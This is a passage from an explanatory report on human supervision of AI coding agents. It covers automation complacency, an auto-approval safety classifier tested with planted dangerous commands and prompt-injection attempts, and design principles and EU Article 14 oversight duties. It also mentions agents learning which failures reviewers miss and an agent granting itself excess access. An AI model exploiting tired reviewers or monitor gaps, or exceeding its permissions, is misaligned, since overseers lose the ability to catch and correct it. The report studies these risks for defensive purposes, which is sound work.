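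Participants' confidence was an equally poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they left the defect in place. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects before seeing the results of their first three tasks and 51% afterwards. Their average confidence hardly changed and they made extra checks no more often, but they recognised more of the defects.

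In these short programs, most people who recognised a defect could fix it. People who recognised an error were much less able to fix it with the aquarium prices or in the AGDebugger study, where most participants knew the errors but could not get the right answer. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the oversight strategy affected people's exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them, according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026).

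Users' impressions can also be a poor guide to whether an interface helps them correct errors. HANSEL's users rated how well it helped them revise wrong answers at 3.93 out of 5, compared with 2.50 for the ordinary interface. But when the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. ParallelPilot's users, by contrast, noticed more easily when agents needed them but did not feel significantly more in control.

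## How supervision weakens with use

The people in these experiments mostly supervised agents for an hour or two, whereas the web-shop developer will do it every day for months. The agents will usually be right, and she will write less and less of the code herself. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this arrangement weakens the abilities a supervisor needs. Her examples came from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automated whatever they could and left people to do the rest, watch the automation and take over when it failed.

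Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. An operator who has only watched for months may be inexperienced again, yet she needs more skill than usual because she takes over when something is already wrong. She also needs to know what state the process is in. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. A developer can usually pause a coding agent while she catches up, which isn't possible with an aircraft.

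Monitoring is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The job is also contradictory. A company installs automation because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks her to check those decisions, although she can only judge whether they look acceptable.

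Bainbridge suspected that the plants of her time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack the knowledge gained that way. Developers who learned to program before agents existed may resemble those earlier operators. Her final irony was that operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they get so little practice.

People who no longer take part in a process are slower to notice a failure and worse at dealing with it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. The half-hour limit doesn't carry over directly to language-model agents, because they produce too much to read rather than too little. But reviewing a long series of harmless approval requests with a dangerous one among them is quite similar to the situations where the limit does apply.

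### Complacency, automation bias and loss of skill

Suppose the web-shop developer's agents have delivered forty features without a fault, and the next one has the mismatched dates. Her supervision could fail in three ways.

If the agents have always been right, a supervisor might skip the check of opening the page with real data. This is complacency if the agents' record doesn't justify skipping it. Skipping it would be sensible if a fault were very rare and easy to repair.

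She might open the page, see a strange date and accept the agent's explanation that her browser settings are to blame. This is automation bias, giving more weight to a machine's advice than to the evidence against it. Or she might reject the explanation but be unable to find the fault in code she no longer knows, which is loss of skill.

A reminder to check the page would help with complacency but wouldn't help a developer who has forgotten how the server works. Complacency can set in within one session, as it seemed to when AMBIPOM's users checked fewer results over time, while skill probably fades over months. Studies don't always separate these problems. The RoboLeader experiments, for example, counted accepting wrong advice as complacency, although it could equally be automation bias.

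### What more automation costs when it fails

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation (DOA). A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more at a given stage of the work or takes over later stages, such as choosing an action. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain the pattern they expected by comparing automation to trees, which fall harder the taller they are.

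Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by results, treating two results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that every increase in automation came with a higher result, and −1 means that every increase came with a lower one.

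| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation clearly helped while it worked, but it tended to leave people less aware and less able to take over. Workload was also lower, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

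The trade-off was much steeper in the six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. The correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. One likely reason is that people who choose the actions themselves have to keep track of the situation. In the web shop, an agent that lists the possible causes of a fault is analysing information, while one that picks the repair is choosing an action. Current coding agents do both. However, the correlations for the individual experiments show that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is much less reliable than it appears.

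The trade-off alone isn't a reason to avoid automation. If agents save the developer two hours a week, she gains about 100 hours a year. Even if she needs 20 more hours to repair one failure a year because she is less familiar with the code, she still saves about 80 hours. But if the failure exposes the customer database, the harm may outweigh the time saved.

### The objection from nuclear control rooms

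Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students. In these four, more automation improved routine performance once, worsened it once and made no significant difference twice. Only one of the four measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. These results are a good reason to doubt that the trade-off applies to experts, but they are too little evidence to show that it doesn't.

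Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported their own experiment, in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, although it was predicted to fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

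Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't tested their claim. The automation helped crews work through procedures and never failed, although a valve in the plant did. They also objected that the study measured awareness by asking crews which readings were important, not what the readings were. The study did not measure routine performance and may have had too few crews to detect an effect on failures. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning rejected the criticisms and kept their conclusion, while Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for complex work.

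The point about the valve matters most for people who supervise agents. If the developer's agents help her trace a fault in an old server, she is in a similar position to the nuclear crews, and more automation may well help her. But the control-room result gives little reason to expect the same benefit when the agents themselves caused the fault, as with the mismatched dates.

Slides published by NASA on this research add that transparency can reduce the harm by supporting situation awareness. The meta-analysis found no such effect from displays, but it included too few experiments to rule one out.

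### The case that agents degrade their supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to language-model agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that reports no experiment of its own. They start from the fact that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do. Testing before release therefore can't cover every failure, and someone has to judge the agent's actions while it works.

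Companies mostly leave supervision to the user, who is also trying to get her own work done. At each request, she would have to judge the action as an expert, foresee its side effects and remember the rest of the plan. Most people can't manage all this, so they take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and passing tests as proof that the code is right. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Each shortcut gives people less practice at looking for evidence, which leaves them less prepared for the next failure.

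Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop, which they present as a risk and do not claim to have observed. Companies often train and evaluate agents on signals from users, such as approvals. If tired users readily approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will favour such summaries, and later users will check even less. An agent could also learn which failures people tend to miss.

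The evidence that people take shortcuts when supervising is stronger than the evidence that they suffer a lasting loss of ability. Many people in the trace experiments approved an answer because the process looked sensible. As evidence of lost ability, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on students who rely on chatbots, developers' own accounts, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This research is mainly about people who let AI do a task for them, which is related to supervising agents but not the same. People who show reduced brain connectivity while using a language model may also still be able to write an essay without it.

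However, supervision can improve with practice, at least over a short period and when people find out what they missed. In the study of silent coding defects, participants fixed more of the defects after they had seen the results of their first three tasks. The developer rarely gets such feedback on the faults she approved.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents differs from using search engines, so people may not adapt to it in the same way. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. They consider better displays necessary but not sufficient, because displays can't relieve a tired reviewer or give her skills she lacks.

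### The remedies and their evidence

The paper has a long list of remedies, some for the companies that build agents and others for the organisations that use them. For the web shop, the main ones might look like this:

| Remedy | How the developer might use it |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | She writes down the date format she expects before she sees the agents' choice |
| Help in regaining awareness | She reviews a finished piece of work as one set of changes, instead of twenty separate requests |
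| Rotation | She writes the tests herself for a morning while an agent does her other work |
| Practice without the agent | She builds one small feature a month by hand |
| Planted errors | Her employer adds a known fault now and then to see whether she catches it |

In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested deliberate friction on people receiving advice from AI. Some participants had to make their own decision, or wait, before they saw the advice. They accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice immediately with an explanation, but people liked the most effective designs least. A developer who can switch the friction off may well do so. The friction also takes time, and if it lengthens each intervention from three minutes to four, the developer's fan-out falls from 4 to 3.25.

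In a 1996 flight-simulation experiment cited by Mitchell and colleagues, people took back an automated engine-monitoring task for ten minutes. Afterwards, they noticed more of the automation's failures than people who had left the task automated throughout. This supports rotation, or briefly returning a task to the supervisor, although watching engine gauges is much simpler than reviewing code. It also suggests that adaptive autonomy could hand work back when the supervisor has been idle for too long.

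Helping people regain awareness depends on displays, and the experiments on transparency and traces gave mixed evidence for those. Mitchell and colleagues give reasons for regular practice without the agent but no results. Bainbridge had already suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a supervisor who misses a planted error could be given a break or retraining. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. An employer could reduce this risk by revealing each planted error soon afterwards. This would also give the developer the feedback she otherwise lacks.

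Organisations could also monitor reviewers, for example by checking whether they spend less time on each review while approving just as much. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adjust to the measure. A developer who knows her employer times her reviews can wait before approving.

### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic responded differently to people's weak attention. In August 2026 it announced that Claude Code, its coding agent, would stop asking users on several subscription plans to approve each action, unless they had chosen another setting. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier instead checks whether actions are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in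 a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

Users had approved 97% of the requests for permission. Many had also stopped reviewing some or all commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a request. Without the classifier, commands would therefore often have run with no review.

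The company's main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom it hired through a research vendor. They worked with the agent in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

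| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers rejected just 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those that it blocked. Some dangerous commands are probably hard for both to recognise, so a person is not an independent second check.

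Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Both Bainbridge and Mitchell et al. would expect this decline, which the classifier didn't show. But Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor decided when to insert the command, so testers who saw it late may have differed in other ways.

The testers had less to lose than a developer working on her own shop, so 13.6% may be too low for people doing real work. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so a fair test also needs to count the harmless actions a classifier blocks. Anthropic's closest figure comes from one customer, where about 10% of sessions included a block.

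### Other comparisons

Anthropic also compared manual and automatic approval in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A language model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval.

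These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its system flagged automatic and manual sessions. If it flagged automatic sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common among automatic sessions overall. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was risky.

Two outside organisations helped test the system. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples of harmful behaviour. The classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and files could take over the agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running with automatic approval. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks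 switched off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

Anthropic concludes that automatic approval matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. The company tested its own product, chose the measures and commissioned the outside work. The gap in the experiment with paid testers is still large enough to be strong evidence against the old permission requests.

The claim about productivity is weaker. Anthropic states that business customers who use automatic approval ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), but it doesn't explain how it made the comparison. The feature may attract keen users who would have produced more without it. More pull requests also mean more work for whoever reviews them.

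### What a 97% approval rate proves

Suppose the developer receives 1,000 requests, of which five are dangerous and 25 are harmless but not what she wants. If she reads everything carefully, she rejects those 30 and approves 97%. If she pays no attention and rejects 30 at random, she also approves 97%, but will most likely catch none of the five. Because the approval rate is the same in both cases, the 13.6% from the planted commands is much more informative about how careful the supervision is.

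Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of plans that people reject, and takes the difference as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That may be true, but people can also reject a plan because they want something different, and a first draft often needs changes. They have little to disagree with in a command such as listing the files in a folder, so the two rates would differ even if people read plans and commands with equal care.

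### What the person still contributes

In Anthropic's examples, the classifier stopped an agent from publishing an internal report on a public site and from giving itself full administrative control when the task required only read access to billing. It could detect these mistakes by comparing the action with the request or with general rules. It has much less information to use when the developer hasn't written down what she wants, or when several harmless actions cause a problem only in combination. Storing dates as numbers isn't dangerous, so the classifier would allow it, and the developer would probably have approved it too if the agent had asked.

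Giving up routine approvals may therefore reduce her protection only slightly, and it frees attention for the plan, the points where the agents' work fits together and the finished page. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks for matters that don't need human judgement, and limits on what an agent may do without approval. They disagree with Anthropic mainly about how much the supervisor needs beyond these measures. Some of the freed attention seems to go back into supervision, since Anthropic's usage study found that experienced users used automatic approval more but also interrupted more often. Supervisors could just as easily use that attention to start more agents.

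Even a developer who approved nearly every request saw the agents' commands and may have picked up some idea of what they were doing, an effect that none of Anthropic's comparisons measured. Without the requests, she depends more on summaries. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A developer who does so after months of automatic approval will be reviewing the hardest cases without the practice she used to get from easy ones.

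## Design principles for orchestrating agents, and the support for each

Designers of software for supervising agents have to decide which requests reach the supervisor, what her screen shows and when the agents stop, but the evidence on these decisions is incomplete. Several researchers have published design principles. Some drew them from the literature and expert opinion, and others from building a system. Few tested whether following the principles improves supervision.

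### Where the published principles come from

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) offers 18 guidelines for products with an AI feature, such as "Make clear what the system can do" and "Support efficient correction". The team, nearly all at Microsoft, collected 168 candidates from industry, press articles and research papers. They grouped these into 35 ideas and dropped any that were too vague ("build trust"), too specific or not about AI, which left 20. Eleven team members then tried these on existing products and cut the list to 18.

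In the main test, 49 people with experience in interface design each examined one AI feature, such as music recommendations or email filtering, and looked for places where it followed or broke each guideline. Across 20 products, they found 313 cases where a feature followed a guideline, 277 where it broke one, and 106 where they judged that the guideline didn't apply. The team reworded nine guidelines that people had confused, and 11 experts preferred the new wording for eight of the nine.

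This is good evidence that the guidelines are clear and relevant to many products, but not that people do better with products that follow them. For example, participants found many features that didn't explain what they did, but nobody measured whether an explanation would have helped the user. Amershi and colleagues also included only guidelines that a designer can check by looking at the interface, so they left out Horvitz's principle of weighing the costs and benefits of each action, which developers have to build into the model. This is a serious gap for someone supervising agents, because that calculation determines which decisions the system shows her.

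*Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) also draws on literature and expert opinion, but it treats the person and the agents as a team. The researchers, from Utrecht University and Delft University of Technology, held a workshop where 15 experts discussed what an agent that carries out tasks on websites would need to work in a team. They combined the experts' ideas with 481 recommendations from 93 studies of people working with language models to produce 27 draft guidelines. Ten other experts applied the drafts to scenarios in which the work had gone wrong, and their comments led to a final list of 24.

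Each guideline is addressed to the agent, the person working with it, the team's designer or the surrounding organisation. For example, organisations should periodically audit their teams. The experts found the guidelines relevant to the coding and legal scenarios but had doubts about the travel scenario, where one asked, "Who is the team here?" The guidelines therefore suit the web shop, but again the experts rated only relevance and clarity, and nobody has tested whether teams that follow them make fewer mistakes.

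Designers can put the guidelines for agents into the standing instructions that an agent receives before it starts work. Yurrita and colleagues assume that the agent can follow them, but a supervisor shouldn't rely on this for anything important. The backend agent may touch customer records by mistake even if its instructions forbid it, whereas software that withholds access will stop it.

In a 2025 talk, *UX Design Principles for (Semi) Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Microsoft Research engineer Victor Dibia drew four principles from building BlenderLM, a prototype that turns written requests into scenes in the 3D modelling program Blender. A single agent that called tools in a loop wasn't enough, so he added a verifier to inspect the scene after each step and a planner to divide the request into steps.

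Dibia's first principle is to show users what the agents can do reliably, for instance with sample requests. Users should also be able to follow the agents' activity, including the time and tokens it takes, and to pause the work, return to an earlier state and resume. Finally, software should estimate the cost or risk of each action before deciding whether to involve the user. Dibia argues that a language model treats all tool calls alike, whether the code adds a ball to the scene or tries to delete the operating system, unless the system distinguishes them.

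Dibia calls these principles provisional. He reports that the verifier and planner improved the results, but gives no figures. He also suggests that only a small share of engineering tasks benefit from several agents, so a designer should first check that one agent can't do the job. Using one agent where possible may be the simplest way to make supervision easier, because it avoids disagreements between agents.

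### Eight principles for several agents

The three sets of guidelines agree most clearly that people should be able to stop or correct an AI easily. They offer much less guidance on how one agent's mistake affects another, which is where supervising a group differs most from supervising one agent. Yurrita and colleagues include a guideline on coordinating tasks that depend on each other, but the advice to show outcomes before steps and to pause only the affected work comes from the design of OrchVis, which Zhou has not tested with users.

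Together with the experiments on plans, displays and autonomy, the published sets suggest eight principles:

| Principle | How it works | Evidence | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on goals first | Corrects misunderstandings before agents build on them | Design argument; a small controlled study suggests that written requirements help people judge results | People change their goals once they see results |
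| Show outcomes before steps | Saves reading, because people tend to check the result first | Design argument, based on watching eight people | Some faults, such as leaked customer records, don't show in the result |
| Reveal detail on demand | Keeps routine reading short | Controlled study, which found no gain in accuracy when people chose the amount of detail | A supervisor who suspects nothing opens nothing |
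| Show dependencies and conflicts | Puts facts from different agents side by side | Design argument; in a controlled study, a graph helped people find errors in maths solutions | The diagram leaves out a connection nobody planned |
| Match autonomy to stakes and reversibility | Saves attention for the costliest mistakes | Controlled study and usage data, both from a company that sells agents | Actions that are harmless alone do damage together |
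| Announce every change of level | Keeps the supervisor's expectations up to date | Design argument; controlled studies show that busy people miss notices | The notice arrives when she is busiest |
| Pause only what is affected | Lets other agents work while she decides | Design argument | An agent outside the pause has already used the faulty work |
| Keep interruption and undoing cheap | Limits the harm from faults noticed late | Usage data: experienced users interrupt more often | Nobody notices the fault, or nobody can reverse the action |

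A controlled study may support only part of a principle. The experiment supporting the principle of matching autonomy to stakes showed that software recognised dangerous commands far more often than people did. It didn't test whether people judge requests better when they have fewer to review, which is the main reason for no longer having them review the rest. Usage data show what people choose to do, but not whether it works.

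Some of the principles also depend on one another. Pausing only what is affected requires a plan graph with an arrow for every connection between the agents' work. The software could make up for a missing arrow by also pausing every agent that had opened the faulty file, if it records which agents open which files.

Which actions need approval also depends on how easily they can be undone. In the earlier example, a 10-second check on an action that goes wrong once in 1,000 times was worthwhile only if the error took nearly three hours or more to repair. If the shop can restore its database in ten minutes, such a check wastes the developer's time. A designer who makes actions easier to undo can therefore remove some approval requests, as long as restoring the database doesn't also erase orders that customers have placed in the meantime.

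Following one principle can make another harder to follow. Amershi and colleagues expect such trade-offs among their guidelines. For example, a system with a complex model may struggle to learn from its user while also telling her how her actions will change its behaviour. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a web page based on their work, offers a workbook to help teams choose which guidelines to put first, but two conflicts need a closer look when people supervise several agents.

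### Fewer interruptions against staying aware

Suppose the developer's three agents send her 60 requests a day between them. She spends 30 seconds answering each one and another 30 seconds returning to her work, so the requests take an hour. If automatic checks handle 57 of them and she decides only the three that involve irreversible actions, she saves 57 minutes. But she also stops seeing most of what the agents do. When one of them asks to change the live customer database, she may not know which earlier decisions led to the request.

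How much awareness the supervisor loses depends on how much she learned from the routine requests. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so they may not have learned much from the harmless ones either. A request to run a single command also doesn't show how two agents' work fits together.

She could instead spend 20 of the 57 minutes on two reviews of the combined work, one at midday and one at the end of the day. In each, she would compare one agent's output with the input the next one needs, perhaps after writing down the format she expects, in line with Mitchell and colleagues' remedies. She would still save 37 minutes, and she would be more likely to notice the mismatched dates than by approving 60 separate commands.

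Periodic reviews delay the discovery of faults. If the reviews are four hours apart, a fault will be two hours old on average by the time she can see it. That is acceptable if she can easily undo two hours of work, but not if an agent has emailed the customers in the meantime. The reviews can therefore replace requests about reversible actions but not the three requests about irreversible ones.

A review is also easier to skip than a request. An agent that needs approval waits until she answers, but the agents keep working if she is too busy for the midday review. The software could make the review a checkpoint by not combining the agents' work until she has done it. This brings back some waiting, but only twice a day and at times she can choose. Amershi and colleagues similarly recommend timing interruptions to fit the user's current task.

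None of the experiments compared regular reviews with individual approvals, so the gain in awareness is a guess. The closest evidence is the flight simulation in which people noticed more failures after briefly taking back a task from the automation, but that task was much simpler.

### Short summaries against finding errors

A supervisor can catch a fault from a display only if the display contains a clue to it and she notices the clue. The chance of catching the fault is the product of the two:

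chance of catching it = chance that the clue is there × chance that she notices it

Shortening the display usually lowers the first number and raises the second. The following figures are invented, but they fit the pattern in the trace studies:

| Display | Clue is there | She notices it if it is there | She catches the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Summary of the agents' steps | 20% | 90% | 18% |
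| List of requirements and assumptions | 60% | 80% | 48% |

Both short displays are easy to read, but one is worse than the full trace and the other is better, because they leave out different parts of it. In the web shop, the software could safely drop failed searches and repeated attempts to run the same command. It should keep the formats that agents pass to one another, any data the agents invented and any requirement they couldn't confirm.

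Even with the best display in this example, the developer misses the fault slightly more often than she catches it. A neat list may then make her more confident in the faulty work, as happened in one of the trace studies. Yurrita and colleagues' experts similarly worried that step-by-step explanations could lead people to rely on agents too much. In response, the researchers changed "Provide explanations for output verification" to "Provide information for output verification".

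The new wording is consistent with the argument for showing recorded facts instead of the reasons agents give, but it won't protect anyone by itself. A display can also leave a requirement unmarked until software or a person has tested it, so that a tick always reflects a test and not only the agent's claim.

Someone still has to check what the summaries leave out. The developer could pick one finished task at random each day and read its full trace. This would catch few faults directly, since most tasks would go unread. But if two of the first 20 traces contained an important fact missing from the summary, she would know that the summaries often omit such facts, though 20 tasks are too few for a precise rate. Dibia's advice to make the whole activity log available is useful here, even if nobody could follow the log while several agents are working.

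### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and systems that are part of certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The web shop's coding agents would probably not count as high-risk. But if the shop also used three agents to hire staff, with one extracting work experience from applications, one scoring the candidates and one writing a shortlist, those agents probably would count.

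The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text, sets out a general duty to design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. It then lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Much of the design remains open:

| The overseer must be able to | What the designer still has to decide |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems | How much of the agents' work to show, and how many agents one person may supervise |
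| Stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much | Whether to warn her, test her with planted errors or have her judge some candidates first |
| Interpret the output correctly | Which reasons to give for a score, and how to show uncertainty |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | How long a rejection stays reversible, and what happens to work based on it |
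| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | What a safe state is when three agents are at different steps |

The last requirement is harder to meet with several agents than with one. If the overseer stops all three hiring agents after someone has changed the criteria, half the candidates may have scores under the old criteria and half under the new, and a shortlist based on those scores would be unfair. A safe stop would also have to prevent anyone from using the shortlist until the agents had scored every candidate again. Pausing only the affected work isn't enough to meet this requirement, because the overseer also needs a way to stop everything.

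Article 14 is weaker on overreliance. It requires a system that enables the overseer to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness may not change what the overseer does. Participants in the study of silent coding defects knew that the supplied checks covered only basic functions but still left most of the defects in place. The article doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch. A provider might argue that an on-screen warning is enough, while a regulator could reply that oversight isn't effective if people miss most of the faults.

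Article 14 also requires oversight to be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The related principle of matching autonomy to stakes limits what an agent may do when a mistake would be serious, whereas Article 14 takes the level of autonomy as given and requires oversight to suit it. The provider may build some oversight measures into the product and leave others to the organisation that uses it.

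The most specific rule concerns systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the rule disproportionate. A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently catches half of the wrong identifications, together they catch 75%. If the same display misleads both, they may catch little more than one person would.

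None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. The duties now apply from these dates:

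| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Used in an area listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date above | Only after a significant change in design |
| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for existing systems also covers new copies of the same model, so a provider can keep selling an unchanged product. How the exemption applies to agents will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. If the provider of the shop's hiring agents puts them on the market before December 2027 and later replaces their language model, it may have to meet the oversight duties from then on. The European Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply the requirements for high-risk systems, including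 Article 14, and these may settle some of the questions in the table of duties.
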